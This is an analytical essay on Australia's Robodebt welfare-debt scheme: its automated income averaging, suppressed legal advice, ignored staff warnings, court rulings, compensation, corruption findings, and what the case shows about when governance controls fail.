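DHS had compared its records with tax data for years, but a mismatch only gave staff a reason to look at the file.

| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| First response to a mismatch | An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient | The recipient received a letter and had to explain the mismatch online |
| Missing pay details | The officer required the employer to supply them | The recipient had to find them |
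| Averaging | Limited, and often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic unless DHS accepted other evidence |
| Period covered | One year at a time | Several past years |
| Volume | About 20,000 reviews a year | 20,000 letters a week from September 2016 |

The job of correcting the system had passed from a trained officer to the recipient accused of owing a debt. Recipients knew when they had worked, but many could not prove it. DHS had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but then asked them about earnings from up to five years earlier. It also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

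In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of recipients did not reply to DHS's attempts to contact them. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, by 27 January 2017, 76% of the people the online system had reviewed had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404.

DHS defended the scheme by pointing out that about 80% of its letters from the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because a person who never opened the letter could end up with a debt.

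In early 2017 Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for DHS, brought back a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, but he did not change the averaging method. An employee who followed the instructions perfectly could still have sent the student a bill for $5,525.

### What happened to the legal advice

The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare law and policy. Its lawyers gave the first warning, and others followed.

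| Date | Advice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers: averaging may not be consistent with the law | DHS continued to develop the proposal |
| January 2017 | The acting head of DHS asks for advice on averaging | The Royal Commission found that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, had the work stopped |
| Early 2017 | A DSS lawyer: averaging is open to DHS "as a last resort", with no statute or case cited | DSS gave it to the Ombudsman |
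| August 2018 | Draft from the law firm Clayton Utz: averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalised it or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors: averaging cannot establish the debt in a case before the Federal Court | DHS recalculated that debt and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General: averaged data cannot prove a debt without further evidence | The government settled a second case and abandoned the method |

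A weakened version of the 2014 advice reached the ministers. A February 2015 briefing told them that the plan would need new legislation, but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it on 20 February. Eleven days later, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. The final version did not mention averaging and claimed that DHS would not change how it assessed income.

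The inquiry did not believe that the plan itself had changed in those weeks. DHS still intended to carry out 866,857 reviews, and the expected gross savings had fallen only slightly, from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion.

Much of the damage came from edits that softened warnings. In January 2015, an official drafted an email warning that the plan "fundamentally changes the assessment of income", but colleagues toned it down, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Officials had sought and received legal advice, so they would have complied with a rule that required them to seek it.

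### Warnings from staff

Colleen Taylor, a front-line compliance officer at DHS, raised concerns with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. She wrote that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", The Mandarin reports. She later went to her director, and in January 2017 she emailed Campbell, the head of the department. Her warnings changed nothing, and the inquiry found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

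Other warnings stopped lower in the hierarchy. After the pilots, staff drafted a briefing for Campbell, but an email in November 2015 said it would not go to her. The inquiry suggested that she may have preferred to hear the results orally, or that her staff may have been afraid to give her bad news.

DHS later hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's operational problems, but never took delivery of its critical report.

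### Rulings that nobody published

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where some members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS corrected the debts in those cases and went on using the method for everyone else.

DHS should have referred the rulings to DSS, which could then have appealed to the tribunal's upper level. An appeal would have made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, whereas first-level decisions stayed unpublished. Recipients who appealed therefore did not know that others had already won. DSS paid little attention until mid-2018, when DHS referred a ruling that led to the Clayton Utz draft.

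### How an inquiry became a defence

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, began examining the scheme in early 2017. DSS supplied the new advice in favour of averaging but not the 2014 advice against it. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS officials handed it over and said that DHS had since changed the process by letting recipients correct the tax data. The inquiry found this untrue, because the plan had always let recipients do so.

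In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised technical faults but concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. DHS employees had contributed a good deal to the text. Ministers and officials cited the report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the investigation left critics in a weaker position than no investigation would have.

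### What ended the scheme

Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The second, Amato, ended in a settlement with a court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would stop relying on such data alone.

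The Australian government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly $1,960 each, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. The inquiry knew of several people who had died by suicide after DHS claimed that they owed debts, and it criticised both departments for never reviewing the whole scheme in response to the deaths.

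### Savings targets and culture

The government wanted savings from the two departments, and ministers expected the package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. The DHS branch that devised the scheme was under pressure to carry out more reviews, and most of the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. According to the summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the focus on savings meant that stopping "was never an option" once the online system was running.

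On culture, the inquiry found that officials felt they had to "just get it done" and that DHS was reluctant to share information with DSS. A senior DHS lawyer knew by early 2017 that the legal arguments for averaging were weak. The inquiry inferred that she did not recommend independent advice because she knew her superiors did not want to hear that they needed it.

The promised savings alone cannot explain why the scheme lasted so long. Officials eventually realised that it would never save as much as they had promised, and DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. The public defence of the scheme continued even as the financial case weakened. The inquiry found that Tudge's changes in 2017 were partly meant to spare the government embarrassment. A more modest savings target might have prevented Robodebt in 2015, but stopping it in 2017 would also have required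 leaders who could admit a mistake.

Inexperience does not explain Robodebt well either. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music* (Wong, 2024) reports that the commission described them as highly experienced, with "impeccable professional reputations". *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (The New Daily, 2024) quotes the commission as saying that some "lost their objectivity" while pursuing a government priority.

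### Corruption findings and unfinished reforms

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate because it did not expect to find significant new evidence. It began an investigation in April 2025 and published the results in March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell of DHS intentionally misled DSS officers during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson of DSS intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

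The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell, Morrison and the senior lawyer. It will not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions made to it are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

The inquiries also differed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The NACC attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. This disagreement between two long investigations may leave future ministers unsure when they would be personally blamed.

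The NACC made no recommendations of its own. It considered that the changes already made to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman were enough to prevent similar corruption.

Reform of automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. In November 2026 there was still no date for a draft of the framework, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. A bill that the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced in September 2026 was still before the lower house. The bill would require agencies to tell people when a decision is automated, explain its basis and guarantee a right to review.

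The same report describes a tool that determines how much home care older Australians receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it are not allowed to correct its results. Robodebt, by contrast, let recipients submit evidence before the system averaged their income.

### Why design cannot guarantee the result

Robodebt supports a general argument about governance controls:

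1. Controls depend on people to report problems, escalate them and act on them.
2. What those people do depends on what their organisation rewards and punishes.
3. Those who set the rewards can also change the control or ignore it.
4. Good design alone therefore cannot guarantee a good result.

The first premise seems to leave out hard blocks. Citigroup's order system stopped $248 billion of mistaken orders without anyone reporting a problem. Software at DHS could have refused to create a debt without pay records for each fortnight. A hard block removes the need for judgement in each case, but someone still has to judge whether to install it, and the people in charge of Robodebt were counting on the savings from averaging.

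The second premise fits some people better than others. Incentives did not silence Taylor, who had nothing obvious to gain from her emails, or the DSS lawyers, who gave unwelcome advice in 2014. Incentives seem to have had more effect on the managers who received the warnings, for whom acting would have meant giving up promised savings or telling a minister that the scheme was unlawful.

Caetano and colleagues describe a milder version of the same problem in 2022 guidance from Australia's Gradient Institute. Organisations have an incentive to underestimate uncertain risks, and staff may under-report them without being told to. If an analyst puts the chance of serious failure at 20% and each of three managers halves the figure before passing it up, the board sees 2.5%, although each manager may have thought the change reasonable. Caetano and colleagues expect underestimation to be worse for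 AI because methods for measuring its risks are immature, which leaves more room for discretion.

Their evidence comes from discussions with risk and compliance staff, so it shows that practitioners recognise the problem but not how common it is. Robodebt also differs from most of the cases they have in mind. They describe many AI risks as unintended results of poor governance, but several DHS officials had read the objection to averaging before the scheme began.

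The third premise is strongest for controls inside an organisation. The head of a department can halt a request for advice or leave a draft unfinished. DHS had no such power over the tribunal, but it could limit the effect of each ruling to a single case. It had the least control over the Federal Court. The government could still have asked Parliament to make averaging lawful retrospectively, though the inquiry thought this would have met strong opposition.

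Robodebt shows that governance controls can fail, but not how often they do. When a control works, such as when a lawyer's memo stops a scheme in its first month, there is no Royal Commission to record it.

Testing has the same limit, because it could not have made DHS act on the results. A scenario test with the student's earnings would have exposed the false debt in minutes, and the 2014 comparison with manual calculations had already done much the same.

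### Designing the incentives as well

A defender of governance design can accept all of this and reply that incentives are part of the design. Auditors can answer to someone other than the department, appeal decisions can bind it, leaders can be held personally liable, and the law can protect staff who speak up. On this view, Robodebt was badly designed because it left too much under the control of two departments.

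The reply is a good one, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a bad scheme faces four controls, each of which misses it 30% of the time. If they fail independently, the scheme gets past all four with a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Now suppose that 20% of the time, leaders withhold facts that all four controls need, so that all of them fail. The probability becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴ = 0.206

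A fifth control that relies on the same facts would lower this probability only from 20.6% to 20.2%. Giving one of the original four its own source of information would help much more. If that control still failed only 30% of the time when leaders withheld the facts, the probability would fall to about 6.6%.

Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would increase independence in this sense. They include a legal duty on departments to assist the Ombudsman, a stronger power for the Ombudsman to obtain information, and publication of important first-level tribunal rulings on social security. Another would give DSS three months to finalise a draft legal opinion or record its reasons for not doing so. Under that rule, DSS would have had to decide what to do with the August 2018 draft by November 2018, a year before the scheme ended, and even a wrong decision would have been recorded.

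Robodebt gives some evidence that outside control can work. Litigation in the Federal Court ended the use of averaging after internal advice, staff complaints and the Ombudsman had failed to stop it. But the litigation depended on two people being willing to sue the government, and it came about four years after the first reviews.

The case for personal accountability is weaker. The corruption findings came 11 years after Withnell's conduct and nine years after Wilson's. An official worried about a minister's immediate reaction may give little weight to a finding that could come a decade later. The Royal Commission wanted the law to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former agency heads, so that they could not avoid investigation by leaving the job.

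Accountability can also make officials more cautious without making their decisions better, as seems to have happened with the bail judges who faced elections.

A channel for reporting misconduct may fail if the people who run it dislike the reports. In October 2026, an Australian government review found that the accounting firm KPMG Australia had mishandled a whistleblower's claims about misuse of clients' confidential information. The firm treated the matter mainly as an employment dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended* (2026). By 2020, KPMG had identified barriers to reporting misconduct and a reluctance to challenge senior people, but the review found little evidence that it had adequately addressed them.

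The government could pressure KPMG because it was one of the firm's customers. The firm agreed not to bid for new federal work, which made up 9.5% of its revenue, until February 2027. The review also recommended barring it from bidding again until independent checks showed that its reforms were "changing behaviour in practice".

The government could apply the same standard to its own reforms, which the NACC judged sufficient without publishing a comparable test of behaviour. An outside auditor could randomly sample adverse draft legal advice, tribunal rulings and staff complaints since 2023, and check what each department did about them within three months.
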